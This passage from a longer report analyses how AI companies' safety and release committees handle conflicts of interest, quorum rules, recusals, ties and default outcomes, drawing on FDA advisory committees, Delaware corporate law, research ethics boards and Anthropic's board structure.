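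Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of participants complied if the adviser had not disclosed this interest and 81% if the adviser had, although disclosure made participants trust the advice less. Many felt that refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. A director may feel the same about opposing a launch after the chief executive has declared a stake in it.

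### When disclosure helps

The same research found ways to reduce this pressure. Participants were less likely to follow bad advice if they chose in private, had time to think first, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. A second, unconflicted adviser could also help, but only if the conflicted adviser's opinion was clearly biased and the estimators received both opinions at once and knew which came from the conflicted adviser.

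Disclosure did reduce bias in other experiments, when the people receiving advice got feedback over several rounds, when they could punish bad advisers, or when advisers were reminded of a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so an answer outside it could only be a lie. Real experts usually have several defensible answers and can favour the profitable one without noticing. Cain was defending his own earlier experiments, but the objection applies well to AI models, since two honest specialists can disagree about what a test result means.

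Advisers' concern for their reputations may not solve the problem either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) reports a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concludes that mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse. It also suggests that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

These experiments have an advantage over the voting records because they assigned disclosure at random, so the advisers who disclosed were otherwise similar to those who did not. But the participants were mostly strangers playing for small sums, and each adviser spoke to one person who knew less. Committee members know one another, may be equally expert, and can challenge a doubtful argument. The experiments show that disclosure can increase bias, but not how often or how much it does so among colleagues.

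### Independent committees in company buyouts

Company buyouts allow a different comparison, between negotiations with and without a special committee of independent directors. In a management buyout, the managers buy the company from its shareholders, so they want a low price even though their job is to get the shareholders a high one. The board can give the negotiation to a special committee of directors who are not part of the bid.

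In *Form Over Substance?*, Matthew Cain and Steven Davidoff studied management buyouts announced from 2003 to 2009. Managers offered a larger premium over the market price when there was a special committee, as one would expect if excluding conflicted people improved the result. But boards choose whether to set up a committee, and those that do may also have better lawyers, a more attractive company or a greater fear of lawsuits, any of which could raise the price on its own.

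Evidence from another kind of buyout, the freezeout, suggests that a committee's value depends partly on who can check its work. In a freezeout, a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else. From 2001, Delaware's courts reviewed these deals strictly if the buyer used a merger but leniently if the buyer made an offer directly to shareholders. Boards typically appointed a special committee in both cases, yet minority shareholders gained less from the deals that courts reviewed leniently.

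Restrepo and Subramanian (2015), in *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes*, compared 79 freezeouts from before a 2005 court opinion with 66 from the eight years after it. The opinion proposed treating both kinds of deal alike, and the gap in shareholders' gains between the two kinds then disappeared. The committees were already in use before the opinion, so the threat of a judge reviewing the price seems to have mattered as well. But buyers chose which form to use, so the two groups of deals may have differed in other ways.

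Adding procedural protections did not always improve outcomes. In 2013 a Delaware court promised lighter review for freezeouts, mergers in which a controlling shareholder buys out the minority, if they had both a special committee and the approval of a majority of the minority shareholders. Minority votes became the norm, but Restrepo (2018), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, found that minority shareholders' gains did not rise. He suggests that strict court review was already protecting them, and he calls the evidence preliminary because freezeouts are rare and controlling shareholders decide which protections to offer.

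Whether companies keep conflicted parties out of a decision depends on the legal benefit of doing so. *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2026) reports that the share of freezeouts with a vote by minority shareholders fell from about 80% to about 45% after three rulings in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally made such votes less attractive to buyers. AI companies have less reason to keep such protections, because no court reviews a release decision more lightly when conflicted members are excluded.

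### From drug committees to release committees

A committee that decides on the release of an AI model is usually smaller than a drug committee. The typical FDA meeting in the study by Lurie and colleagues had nine members and four voting consultants, while a release committee might have five members. Suppose members vote independently, and each has a 50% chance of voting for release, or 60% with a conflict. The chance that a majority votes for release is then 50% when nobody has a conflict, 58% when two members do and 68% when all five do.

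The finding that excluding conflicted members never reversed a drug committee's vote depended on large committees, many unanimous votes and prior screening for the biggest conflicts. It therefore offers little reassurance for a small body with a close decision. The 2005 painkiller meeting is probably a better guide to what can happen when many voters have conflicts of interest and opinion is divided.

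Shared equity makes the comparison even harder. On seven of the 16 drug committees, members had conflicts at no more than 20% of attendances, so the FDA could often find unconflicted experts. An internal group at an AI company may have no unconflicted members, and all of them are equivalent to a drug sponsor's staff, who have no vote on FDA committees. Pham-Kanter's results suggest which way such people will lean, but the effect could be larger than any she measured.

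The results are weak evidence for preferring outside experts who have worked for several AI developers over those who have advised only the company in question. However, developers may be reluctant to show confidential test results to someone who also advises a rival.

Disclosure is less likely to help when a committee works in secret. Members of a drug committee declare their interests publicly, so journalists and critics can compare the declarations with the votes. Members of a release committee usually declare theirs only to one another, and if they all hold equity, they learn nothing new. The committee also gets poor feedback on its decisions, since an unsafe model may, by chance, cause no visible harm. But it can still have its lawyer announce a conflict, get a second opinion from someone without one, and vote by secret ballot.

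Urgency makes even these steps difficult. The FDA must publish a financial waiver at least 15 days before a meeting, but a release committee may discover a conflict only a few days before a launch, leaving little time to find a replacement or let members think over a conflicted expert's advice. A company that wants an unconflicted second opinion therefore has to choose someone, and arrange their access to confidential results, before it knows who will need replacing.

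The warning about disclosure applies best to AI bodies. It comes from controlled experiments, and its main mechanism is that people feel freer to push their own interest after warning others about it, which does not depend on the subject or on public meetings. The loss of expertise that Cooper and Golec found probably applies too, and may be worse for AI because fewer people understand the newest models. Together, these findings favour hearing from conflicted specialists without giving them a vote, though neither the drug studies nor the experiments tested that arrangement directly.

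AI companies could produce better evidence. A committee could ask each member for a private provisional vote after reading the papers and another after the discussion. Comparing the two over enough decisions would show whether members moved towards the position of conflicted colleagues, which a final tally cannot reveal. For low-risk decisions, the committee could also test the effect of exclusion by choosing at random whether conflicted specialists join the discussion or submit only written evidence.

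## Quorum: how many must be present and who is counted

Excluding conflicted members leaves fewer people to make a decision, and the quorum rule determines whether those who remain are enough.

### What a quorum prevents and what it allows

A quorum stops a small faction from acting in the name of the whole body. Without one, two members of a nine-member board could meet while the others were travelling, approve a release and bind the company. But members who expect to lose a vote can also use the quorum to block it, if enough of them stay away.

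The size of the quorum determines how easily members can block a decision by staying away, and how few members can make one. If *m* members can count towards a quorum of *q*, it takes *m* − *q* + 1 absences to prevent a valid meeting. In a committee of five with a quorum of four, two opponents of a halt could block it by staying away, even if the other three wanted it. With a quorum of three, three members would have to stay away, but if only three attend and a majority of those present can decide, two votes are enough for a decision.

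If the quorum is a simple majority, a minority cannot prevent a meeting by staying away when every seat is filled and nobody has a conflict. Vacancies and recusals can make this possible, depending on whether the rules count empty seats and conflicted members.

### Delaware's rules for boards and committees

Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets a board's default quorum at a majority of the total number of directors. A company can require more. Its bylaws can also require less, down to one third of the total, unless its certificate of incorporation rules this out. For a nine-member board, the default quorum is five and the minimum is three. A majority of the directors present can then act, so three directors could carry a decision with a quorum of five, and two could with a quorum of three.

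The total used to calculate a quorum includes empty seats, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (2020) shows. Applied Energetics had three board seats, but by February 2016 George Farley was its only remaining director. He issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Vice Chancellor Laster held that both acts were invalid because a three-seat board needed two directors for a quorum. Laster also ruled that the court could validate such acts afterwards, so a decision taken without a quorum may still become valid.

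Under section 141, the quorum for a committee of the board is based only on the directors "then serving". A full committee of five needs three members present. If two leave, the quorum falls to two, and if four leave, the last member can act alone. Vacancies therefore concentrate the committee's power in its remaining members. On a five-seat board, by contrast, the quorum stays at three however many directors leave, so vacancies can stop the board from acting.

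In October 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the shareholders each had three directors on Anthropic's seven-seat board, and one seat was empty. If Anthropic kept Delaware's default quorum, four directors had to be present, so either group could have prevented a meeting by staying away. With the trust's fourth director in place, its directors could have formed a quorum alone.

Section 141 also covers non-profit corporations such as the OpenAI Foundation, unless their certificates provide otherwise. If the Foundation's SSC has five members and follows the default, any three are a quorum and two of those three can order a halt. OpenAI has not published the committee's quorum.

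Directors can act without a meeting if every member of the board or committee consents in writing or electronically. This can be quick, but any one member can prevent it by not signing. The statute makes no exception for members with a conflict, so a recused member must either sign a decision they were supposed to stay out of or force the others to hold a meeting. Written consent also doesn't avoid the quorum requirement. Farley had signed one consent as sole director and another as the sole member of a compensation committee that the board had suspended in 2012, but Laster held that one director could not use written consent to do what he could not do at a meeting.

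### Whether a conflicted member counts

Under Delaware's section 144, interested directors "may be counted in determining the presence of a quorum", so a board can still work when many of its directors have a stake in a deal. The section's protection from liability depends on the votes of the disinterested directors, so interested directors can help form a quorum without deciding the result.

The British government's standard constitution for private companies takes the opposite approach. Under *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, a director with an interest in a transaction is "not to be counted as participating", either for the quorum or for the vote. Shareholders can vote to set this rule aside. A director also still counts if the conflict comes from a benefit scheme, which could be an ordinary staff share scheme, that is open to employees and directors and gives directors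 no special benefits. The quorum is two directors unless the board sets a higher number.

US institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics boards that review studies on human subjects, have the strictest rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a member with a conflicting interest may not take part in reviewing a project "except to provide information requested by the IRB". FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), written with the federal office that protects research subjects, adds that recused members do not count towards the quorum. The minutes must not record their recusal as an abstention, because an abstaining member is still present and counts.

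Like section 144, the UK rule covers only particular transactions, not the general release of a model. An AI company could still use either counting method with its own, broader definition of a conflict.

### Three rules applied to one committee

Suppose a safety committee has five seats, one of them vacant. Two of the four serving members own shares in the company and have a conflict of interest under its rules. The other two have no conflict.

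| Rule | Members needed | Members who can count | Can the committee act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's default for committees | 3 | 4 | Yes, if both unconflicted members and at least one conflicted member attend |
| UK model articles | 2 | 2 | Yes, if both unconflicted members attend |
| US research ethics board | 3 | 2 | No, unless an unconflicted alternate takes a seat |

Under Delaware's rule, the two shareholders can stop the committee from meeting by staying away together. If the committee has to act to halt a release, they can protect the release this way without voting or explaining their view. If both attend but abstain, four members are present and a decision needs three votes, so the two unconflicted members cannot pass anything. If only one shareholder attends, three members are present and two votes are enough. The rule also fits badly with full recusal, because a member who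 has left the room is hard to count as present.

The unconflicted members have other ways to act under Delaware law. The company could have lowered the committee's quorum in advance to one third of the serving members, which here means two people. If the bylaws let the unconflicted members choose substitutes, the two of them can do so without a quorum.

The UK rule excludes the shareholders and still lets the committee act, but only because the quorum is two. Either of the two remaining members can block a decision by being absent. If the board had raised the quorum to three, the committee could not act on this matter.

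An ethics board in this position would already breach the regulations, which require at least five members. Even with the fifth seat filled, all three unconflicted members would have to attend to make a quorum. *Quorum* (2025), a training presentation for the University of California San Diego's ethics boards, also gives three as the quorum for a five-member board. Alternates can count toward the quorum, and the FDA guidance lets an alternate replace a conflicted member for a single study.

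The ethics-board approach suits a safety committee best, provided the company appoints alternates before it needs them. Without alternates, a few share grants could leave the committee unable to form a quorum. A company that cannot find alternates could set the quorum at a majority of the unconflicted members, with a minimum of two. In the example, both unconflicted members would have to attend, but the shareholders could no longer prevent the meeting.

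Whoever rules on conflicts can also decide whether there is a quorum. Under the UK model articles, the chair has the final say on whether another director may take part, and the other directors decide whether the chair may. A chair who wanted to avoid a vote could end the meeting by ruling that one more member had a conflict. Such a ruling would achieve much less if the rules let the remaining members seat an alternate at once.

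### Quorums that require a kind of member

An ethics board cannot review a study at a meeting unless a majority of its members are present, including at least one "whose primary concerns are in nonscientific areas". If the only non-scientist on a fifteen-member board is absent, the board has no quorum even if the other fourteen members attend. The requirement lasts for the whole meeting, so the board must also stop voting if the non-scientist leaves early. This presumably ensures that someone who doesn't share the researchers' outlook hears every case.

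A safety committee may need a quorum rule that requires technical experts to be present, because its independent members often lack technical knowledge. Under Delaware's default quorum rule, three members of a five-member SSC could meet and approve a release without either of its AI specialists, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

If a committee cannot approve a release unless an independent technical member is present, managers who want to release a model have a reason to fill that seat quickly when it is vacant. They also have a reason to prefer a specialist who is likely to agree with them, so they should not control the appointment.

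Such a rule makes a second specialist more important. If the only specialist is unavailable for one meeting in ten, a tenth of release decisions have to wait. With two specialists who are each absent that often, and whose absences are unrelated, one in a hundred has to wait. A lone specialist could also refuse to attend until the company met some demand, which would amount to a veto nobody intended to grant.

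The committee should need a specialist present only to approve a release. If it also needed one to order a halt, an illness or a recusal could leave it unable to stop a dangerous model. Members without technical knowledge may sometimes halt a safe model, but the committee can correct the mistake when the specialist returns.

The company also has to define who counts as a technical specialist. Ethics boards must keep a list of their members with their degrees, relevant experience and any employment or other relationship with the institution. A similar public list would let outsiders judge whether a safety committee's specialist was qualified and independent. An invited consultant would be a poor substitute for a specialist member, because ethics boards do not let consultants vote and a company could choose a different one for each model.

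A member whose presence is required can still be outvoted. Ethics boards approve research by a majority of the members present, so the non-scientist can lose the vote. A technical member could lose too, but the other members would at least have heard the objection, and the minutes could record it.

### Losing a quorum through vacancies and removals

The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between American employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. At the end of 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two within days. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board*, the four tried to keep the board working by delegating its powers. The law allowed them to delegate to a group of at least three, so they chose three members, including one whose term was about to end. When he left, the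 other two carried on, reasoning that they were a quorum of the group.

The two members decided almost 600 cases between January 2008 and March 2010, according to DiVito (2014). New Process Steel challenged their decisions against it, and in June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled for the company, five to four. The Court rejected the government's arguments that a vacancy in the group had no effect and that letting two members act served Congress's aim of an efficient board. The ruling cast doubt on hundreds of the two members' decisions.

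The Court still allowed two members of a three-member panel to decide a case if the third was disqualified from it (Mondaq, 2010). The board had to have three sitting members at all times, but they did not all have to take part in every decision. A safety committee could likewise keep making decisions after a recusal but not after a resignation. A recused member remains available for other matters, while an empty seat provides no check until someone fills it.

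A board can also lose its quorum if someone removes members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the labour board, which already had vacancies. *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes how that single dismissal stopped the board from working. The board has since recovered, and it already had three members when the Senate confirmed James Macy and gave David Prouty, a sitting member, a second term in August 2026 (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*).

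The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether US intelligence agencies respect people's privacy, has not recovered in the same way. The president removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board could not start new projects, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Williams was still the only member in April 2026. James (2026) was still urging the courts to protect the board in mid-November, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

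The privacy board had prepared for this. In a February 2025 talk, Williams said that the full board had adopted a policy in October 2024 that let staff continue and publish their analysis as long as one member remained. PCLOB's *Policy 102-01* lets staff keep working unless the board restricted them while it had a quorum or the remaining members unanimously restrict them now. As the only remaining member, Williams could therefore stop the staff's work alone.

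In April 2026, shortly before a disputed surveillance power was due to expire, the staff published a report that largely praised it. Civil liberties groups questioned whether the findings were valid, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The policy let the board keep producing reports, but with only one member, and so only one party, left to oversee them, critics had reason to doubt that they were the board's work.

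In July 2026, Trump emptied the leadership of the US commission that deals with voting technology. Career staff could continue daily operations, but the vacancies threatened decisions on standards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*). A safety committee that lacks a quorum should likewise let its staff keep testing models and collecting evidence, so that it loses less time once it has a quorum again. It should be much more cautious about letting them approve a release in its name.

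Dismissals like these may become more common in government. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire members of independent agencies without restriction (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The ruling doesn't apply to companies, but in any body with a quorum rule, whoever can remove enough members can stop it from acting.

Members can also end a quorum by resigning together. Resignations in 2022 effectively ended Axon's ethics board. Schuett and colleagues note that later that year Axon announced a replacement that gives feedback on a limited number of products. A mass resignation draws attention to a dispute, but it also lets the company choose new members and give them a narrower task.

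### Boycotts

Members can boycott a meeting without giving up their seats. The best-known research on this tactic concerns referendums, which in some countries are valid only if enough people vote. Suppose there are 100 voters and at least 50 must take part. If 35 vote for a proposal and 25 against, it passes. If the 25 opponents stay at home, only 35 people vote and the proposal fails. The quorum is meant to ensure wide participation, but it reduces turnout here because opponents do better by not voting.

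In a laboratory experiment, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg found that requiring a minimum turnout led fewer people to vote and encouraged boycotts (*Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, 2016).

Committee members have the same incentive and can organise a boycott more easily. A referendum boycott needs thousands of people to stay away when they cannot be sure what the others will do, while two directors can simply agree to do it. Each absence also matters more on a committee. In the example with one vacancy and two conflicted members, a single absent member can prevent a decision under the UK rule.

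But a committee member risks more by boycotting than a voter does. Nobody usually knows why a voter stayed at home, and many people abstain because they don't care. Committee members know who is missing and can ask why. Directors also have legal duties to the company, have to keep working with their colleagues and may lose their seats. The experiment is therefore good evidence that quorums create a motive for boycotts, but weak evidence of how often committee members would act on it. A member with a plausible excuse, such as a flight or a family commitment, would risk considerably less.

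A member can also block a vote by attending and then walking out, if that breaks the quorum. Under the FDA guidance, an ethics board may not vote once it has lost its quorum. The guidance recommends that minutes record arrivals and departures in enough detail to show that the quorum lasted. On a safety committee, such a record would also show whose departure broke the quorum.

One remedy is to allow a smaller quorum at a second meeting if the first lacks a quorum. The UK model articles let directors without a quorum vote to call another meeting, but they do not lower the quorum for it. A committee of five with a quorum of four could accept three at a second meeting a day later. Two absent members could then delay the decision by a day but not prevent it. Conflicted members should still not count toward the smaller quorum, or a faction could make the first meeting fail and take over the second.

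### Urgent decisions

Suppose a company learns late on a Saturday that intruders are using stolen passwords to reach a model with dangerous abilities. The safety committee may have an hour to decide whether to shut off access. Company law makes it fairly easy for a board to meet that quickly. According to a guide for companies by the law firm DLA Piper, Delaware's statute sets no notice period for board meetings, although a company's bylaws may set one. The UK model articles let any director call a meeting and do not require written notice. They also let directors waive their right to notice up to seven days after the meeting.

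Members do not have to be in the same room. Delaware law treats directors on a conference call as present if everyone can hear everyone else. Under the UK articles, it does not matter where directors are or how they communicate, as long as each can pass on information and opinions to the others. Ethics boards also count members who join by telephone or video, but only if they received the documents in advance. Members may not vote by email before the meeting or send a substitute. An absent member can send an opinion, which the others may consider but must not count as a vote.

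The ethics boards' requirement is worth copying for release decisions, because a member who joins a call without the test results can do little but trust the presenter. Applying it to an emergency halt would be a mistake, because the documents may not exist yet.

Short notice makes a low quorum more dangerous. If a committee's quorum is two, managers could call a meeting when the sceptical members are unavailable, and two other members could approve a release without them. A committee can guard against this by requiring several days' notice for approvals and none for halts. Every member should receive the notice, including those unlikely to attend. The notice given before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 became part of the dispute over that decision.

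When even a conference call would take too long, ethics boards let one person act first, though no one can start a study this way. The FDA guidance describes a chair or institutional official suspending a study outside a meeting to protect its subjects. That person should report the suspension to the board, which can then lift it or end the study. Researchers normally need the board's approval before changing a study, but they may make a change without it to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject.

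A safety committee could give its chair the same one-way power to suspend access to a model or delay its release until the committee meets. Delaware law allows this, because a board committee can have a single member and hold most of the board's powers. The chair would be in a stronger position than Farley was, since a board with a valid quorum would have granted the power in advance. The committee should also name a deputy, in case the chair is unreachable or has a conflict.

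The company then has to decide how long the suspension lasts. If it expires after 72 hours unless the committee renews it, members who want the model back online can block renewal by staying away. If it lasts until the committee votes, a chair who expects to lose can delay the meeting. The suspension should therefore continue until a valid meeting decides otherwise, and any member should be able to call that meeting.

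## Thresholds, ties and what happens when no decision is reached

A committee can meet with a quorum and still fail to decide. Its members may split evenly, or a motion may get more votes for than against and still fall short of the threshold. The default outcome then determines what happens to the model. Members who prefer that outcome only have to prevent a decision, which is usually easier than winning a vote.

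### Approval to release or approval to pause

Absences, ties and recusals block a model's release if the committee has to approve it, but allow the release if the committee has to vote for a pause to stop it.

Drug regulation in the United States uses both defaults. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but it can start testing one on people 30 days after sending the agency its plans, unless the agency objects. A trial involves a limited number of patients under medical supervision, so letting it begin by default is less dangerous than letting sales begin that way.

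AI companies mostly let releases proceed by default. The approval right in the California memorandum may have reversed this at OpenAI, and the marginal-risk procedure is an exception at Anthropic. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask how the company would resolve disagreements among managers, the board and the trust, and who ensures that it has the required approvals before it proceeds. The second question matters because an approval rule has little force if engineers can switch a model on without seeing the approval.

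One argument for requiring approval is that a mistaken release can be harder to undo than a mistaken delay. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes but cannot take back what users have already learned or done. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy. Requiring approval also gives managers a reason to send complete test results on time. If a release goes ahead unless the committee votes to stop it, managers who want to launch gain from sending the results late.

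The main argument against requiring committee approval before each release is that keeping the current version in use may also be dangerous. Suppose criminals exploit a flaw in a released model 20 times a day, and a new version would stop nine in ten of those attempts. If the committee takes ten days to meet and approve the new version, 180 attempts that it would have stopped will succeed. If approval has to be unanimous, any one member can also block every release. And a committee that has to approve every minor update may stop reading the papers closely.

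A company can reduce these drawbacks by using different defaults for different decisions. A stricter filter or a cut in the number of users could take effect at once and stay in force unless the committee reverses it, while a more capable model would need approval. New versions that both fix a flaw and add abilities are difficult to classify, because managers could describe almost any launch as a fix. For these, a company could borrow the rule for drug trials and let the release proceed after a fixed number of days unless the committee objects. The waiting period should start only when the committee has the full test results.

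### What the votes are counted against

The number of votes needed for a majority depends on what the rules count. For example, a board might have eleven seats, two of them vacant. Two of the nine directors miss the meeting, and two of the seven who attend abstain. A majority of all seats is six votes, a majority of serving directors is five, a majority of those present is four, and a majority of votes cast is three. If three directors vote for a pause and two against, the pause passes only if the rules require a majority of votes cast.

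By default, a Delaware board needs a majority of the directors present to pass a motion. A director who attends and abstains therefore makes a motion harder to pass, while one who leaves before the vote may make it easier, if a quorum remains. When a company measures votes against a larger total, motions fail more often and the default outcome applies. A committee that has to vote to stop a release should therefore count only the votes cast, with a quorum so that two or three members can't decide alone. If it has to vote to allow a release, measuring votes against all serving members is safer.

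A required share above half strengthens the default in the same way. Under the March 2025 version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state, some board decisions could require the approval of either a director elected by investors or at least 61% of the directors then serving. With seven directors, 61% means five votes, so a four-to-three majority would have been enough only if it included a director elected by investors. An unpublished agreement listed the decisions covered, so it is hard to say whether any of them concerned safety. The rule was gone from the certificate by September 2026, according to loops.

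Some bodies require a fixed number of votes however many members are available. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces the law on campaign money, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Most of its important actions need four votes, so if the two parties' members disagree, the commission takes no action. The rule keeps either party from using the commission against the other, but it also lets a campaign escape enforcement with the support of only three commissioners.

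### Five members, two recusals

Suppose a committee of five votes on whether to pause a release, and each member independently votes for the pause with probability 0.6. The chance that at least *k* of *n* members vote for it is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

Here *p* is each member's probability of voting for the pause, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of *n*. For at least three votes out of five, the terms are 0.346 for exactly three, 0.259 for exactly four and 0.078 for all five. They add up to a 0.68 chance of a pause.

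Now suppose two members recuse themselves. If a pause needs a majority of the remaining three, two votes are enough, and the chance of a pause is 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.65. If the rules still require three votes, all three must agree, and the chance falls to 0.6³ = 0.22. That is about a third of the chance with the full committee, even though no member has become less worried about the model.

The default matters just as much. The next table compares a committee that needs a vote to pause a model with one that needs a vote to release it, on the assumption that anyone who does not want a pause votes for release.

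| Members voting | Votes required | Chance the model is held back if a pause needs the votes | Chance it is held back if a release needs the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

With an odd number of voters and a simple majority, one side always wins, so the default never applies. With four voters, there is a 35% chance of a two-two tie, which the default then settles. In the last row, the same three people with the same opinions hold the model back 22% of the time under one default and 94% under the other.

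### Correlated votes and unusual absentees

The formula assumes that votes are independent, which is unlikely on a real committee. Members read the same test report, hear the same presenter and often share a profession. If they always voted alike, the chance of a pause would be 0.6 in every row of the table, whatever the threshold or default.

Partial agreement is more realistic. For example, half the models before the committee might be plainly dangerous, with each member voting to pause them with probability 0.9, and the other half ambiguous, with a probability of 0.3. The average is still 0.6. With two members recused and three votes still required, the overall chance of a pause is 0.38, compared with 0.22 if votes were uncorrelated. Correlation therefore makes the fixed threshold look less harmful on average, but the committee still pauses only 73% of the plainly dangerous models. A majority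 of the three remaining members would pause 97% of them, and a majority of all five would pause 99%.

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of a larger committee. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is more often right than wrong and votes independently. Five members who all depend on one flawed test will tend to make the same mistake, and adding two more who depend on the same test will not help much.

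The recused members might also have voted differently from the rest. Suppose the two recused members own shares and would each have voted for a pause with probability 0.3, while the other three remain at 0.6. If all five vote, the chance of a pause is 0.46. Recusal raises it to 0.65 if two of the remaining three votes are enough, but lowers it to 0.22 if the rules still require three votes. In that case, the shareholders make a pause less likely by recusing themselves than by voting.

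Under a fixed threshold, an absence always has the same effect as a vote against a pause, so recusing a shareholder who might have voted for one makes a pause less likely. If the two recused members are unusually cautious, each with a 0.9 probability of voting for a pause, removing them cuts the chance of a pause from 0.88 to 0.65 under the flexible threshold and to 0.22 under the fixed one. A company that requires recusals should therefore either base the threshold on the number of members still entitled to vote or seat alternates.

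### Anthropic's deadlock vote

A board with seven directors cannot tie if all of them vote. Anthropic's board could tie after May 2026, when Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, gave up one of the trust's seats and left six directors. Loops guessed that he left because of a conflict of interest. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; Yasmin Razavi, whom shareholders had elected; and Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan from the trust's side.

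If six directors vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, they tie 31% of the time. Directors elected by the same body may tend to vote together, which would make ties more common on this board. They may also ignore who elected them, and nobody outside the board knows how its votes have divided.

The March 2025 version of the certificate of incorporation called a tied question a "Deadlocked Matter" and gave the chief executive, if he was also a director, an additional vote to decide it. He did not get the additional vote on any matter in which he was "not disinterested" or had "a conflict of interest". Delaware law lets a certificate give one director more votes than another and then counts majorities by votes rather than by directors, so the additional vote turns a three-three tie into four to three.

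The effect of this extra vote depends on what happens by default when the board is tied. If three directors move to stop a release and three oppose them, including the chief executive, the motion fails anyway and his second vote changes nothing. But suppose Anthropic needs the board to approve a Risk Report because its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. A tie would block the report, but the chief executive could approve it with his second vote, leaving only the trust to object. The clause therefore mattered most in the one procedure where a divided board would otherwise stop the company from going ahead. The chief executive could also use his second vote to impose a halt that half the board opposed.

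The chief executive's extra vote also applies only to a tie. If three directors vote for a motion, two vote against and one abstains, the motion fails under Delaware's default rule because three is not a majority of the six directors present. The chief executive can't use the extra vote to pass it because the vote was not tied.

### Whether the chief executive's shares would remove the extra vote

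Amodei has a large financial interest in a release. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of his or her equity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, those shares are worth about $21 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A release that raised the share price by 1% would add about $213 million, or about $43 million after the pledge.

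Even so, the exception probably would not apply to an ordinary release. Under Delaware's definition of a disinterested director, gains that all stockholders share do not count against the director, and section 365(c) treats stock ownership similarly.

The best counterargument rests on the word "or". The clause removes the extra vote if the chief executive is not disinterested or if he has a conflict of interest. Courts generally try to give each part of a document some meaning, so the second phrase could cover conflicts that the first does not. Under Thompson's definition, holding $21 billion of shares is plainly a conflict when deciding whether a model is safe.

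But almost every important business decision affects the share price. If owning shares were enough to trigger the exception, a founder with a large holding could hardly ever break a tie, and the clause would be of little use. A judge would probably read the exception more narrowly, to cover interests such as a second job with a customer. It would apply more clearly to a vote on the chief executive's dismissal. A tied vote would then fail, and he would keep his job.

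The clause does not specify who decides whether the exception applies. If the question concerned one of six directors, the other five could decide it without a tie if they all voted. A company that wanted the exception to cover releases could add that owning its shares counts as a conflict in decisions about a model's safety.

### After the listing

Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed its shares in November 2026. Zinner reports that the trust can still elect four of the seven directors. Coverage of the listing does not make clear whether the chief executive kept his extra vote or whether the trust has filled Kreps's seat, so the old clause and the vacancy may both be out of date.

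If the seat is now filled, the board can tie only if a director is absent, abstains or is recused. If the seat is still empty and the extra vote no longer exists, a three-three split leaves the default in place, so an ordinary release continues and a marginal-risk report goes unapproved. Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That phrase refers to the number of seats, so it does not guarantee that the trust's directors will outnumber the others at a given meeting.

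The trust can tie as well. It has five seats, and Lichtenberg counted four trustees in office in October, after physicist Christopher Stubbs joined. If the four split evenly on a marginal-risk report, the trust has not approved it, unless the trust's own rules break the tie. Trustees also choose new trustees by majority vote, so an even split over a candidate could keep the fifth seat empty and leave the trust open to further ties.

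### A chair's casting vote

The simplest remedy for a tie is to give somebody a second vote. The British model articles for private companies give it to whoever chairs the meeting, unless a conflict bars that person from taking part. Anthropic's clause gave it to the chief executive instead, with a similar exception. For a decision about a release, a chair from outside the company is a better choice, but not every chair is an outsider. Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also its president and the chief executive's sister.

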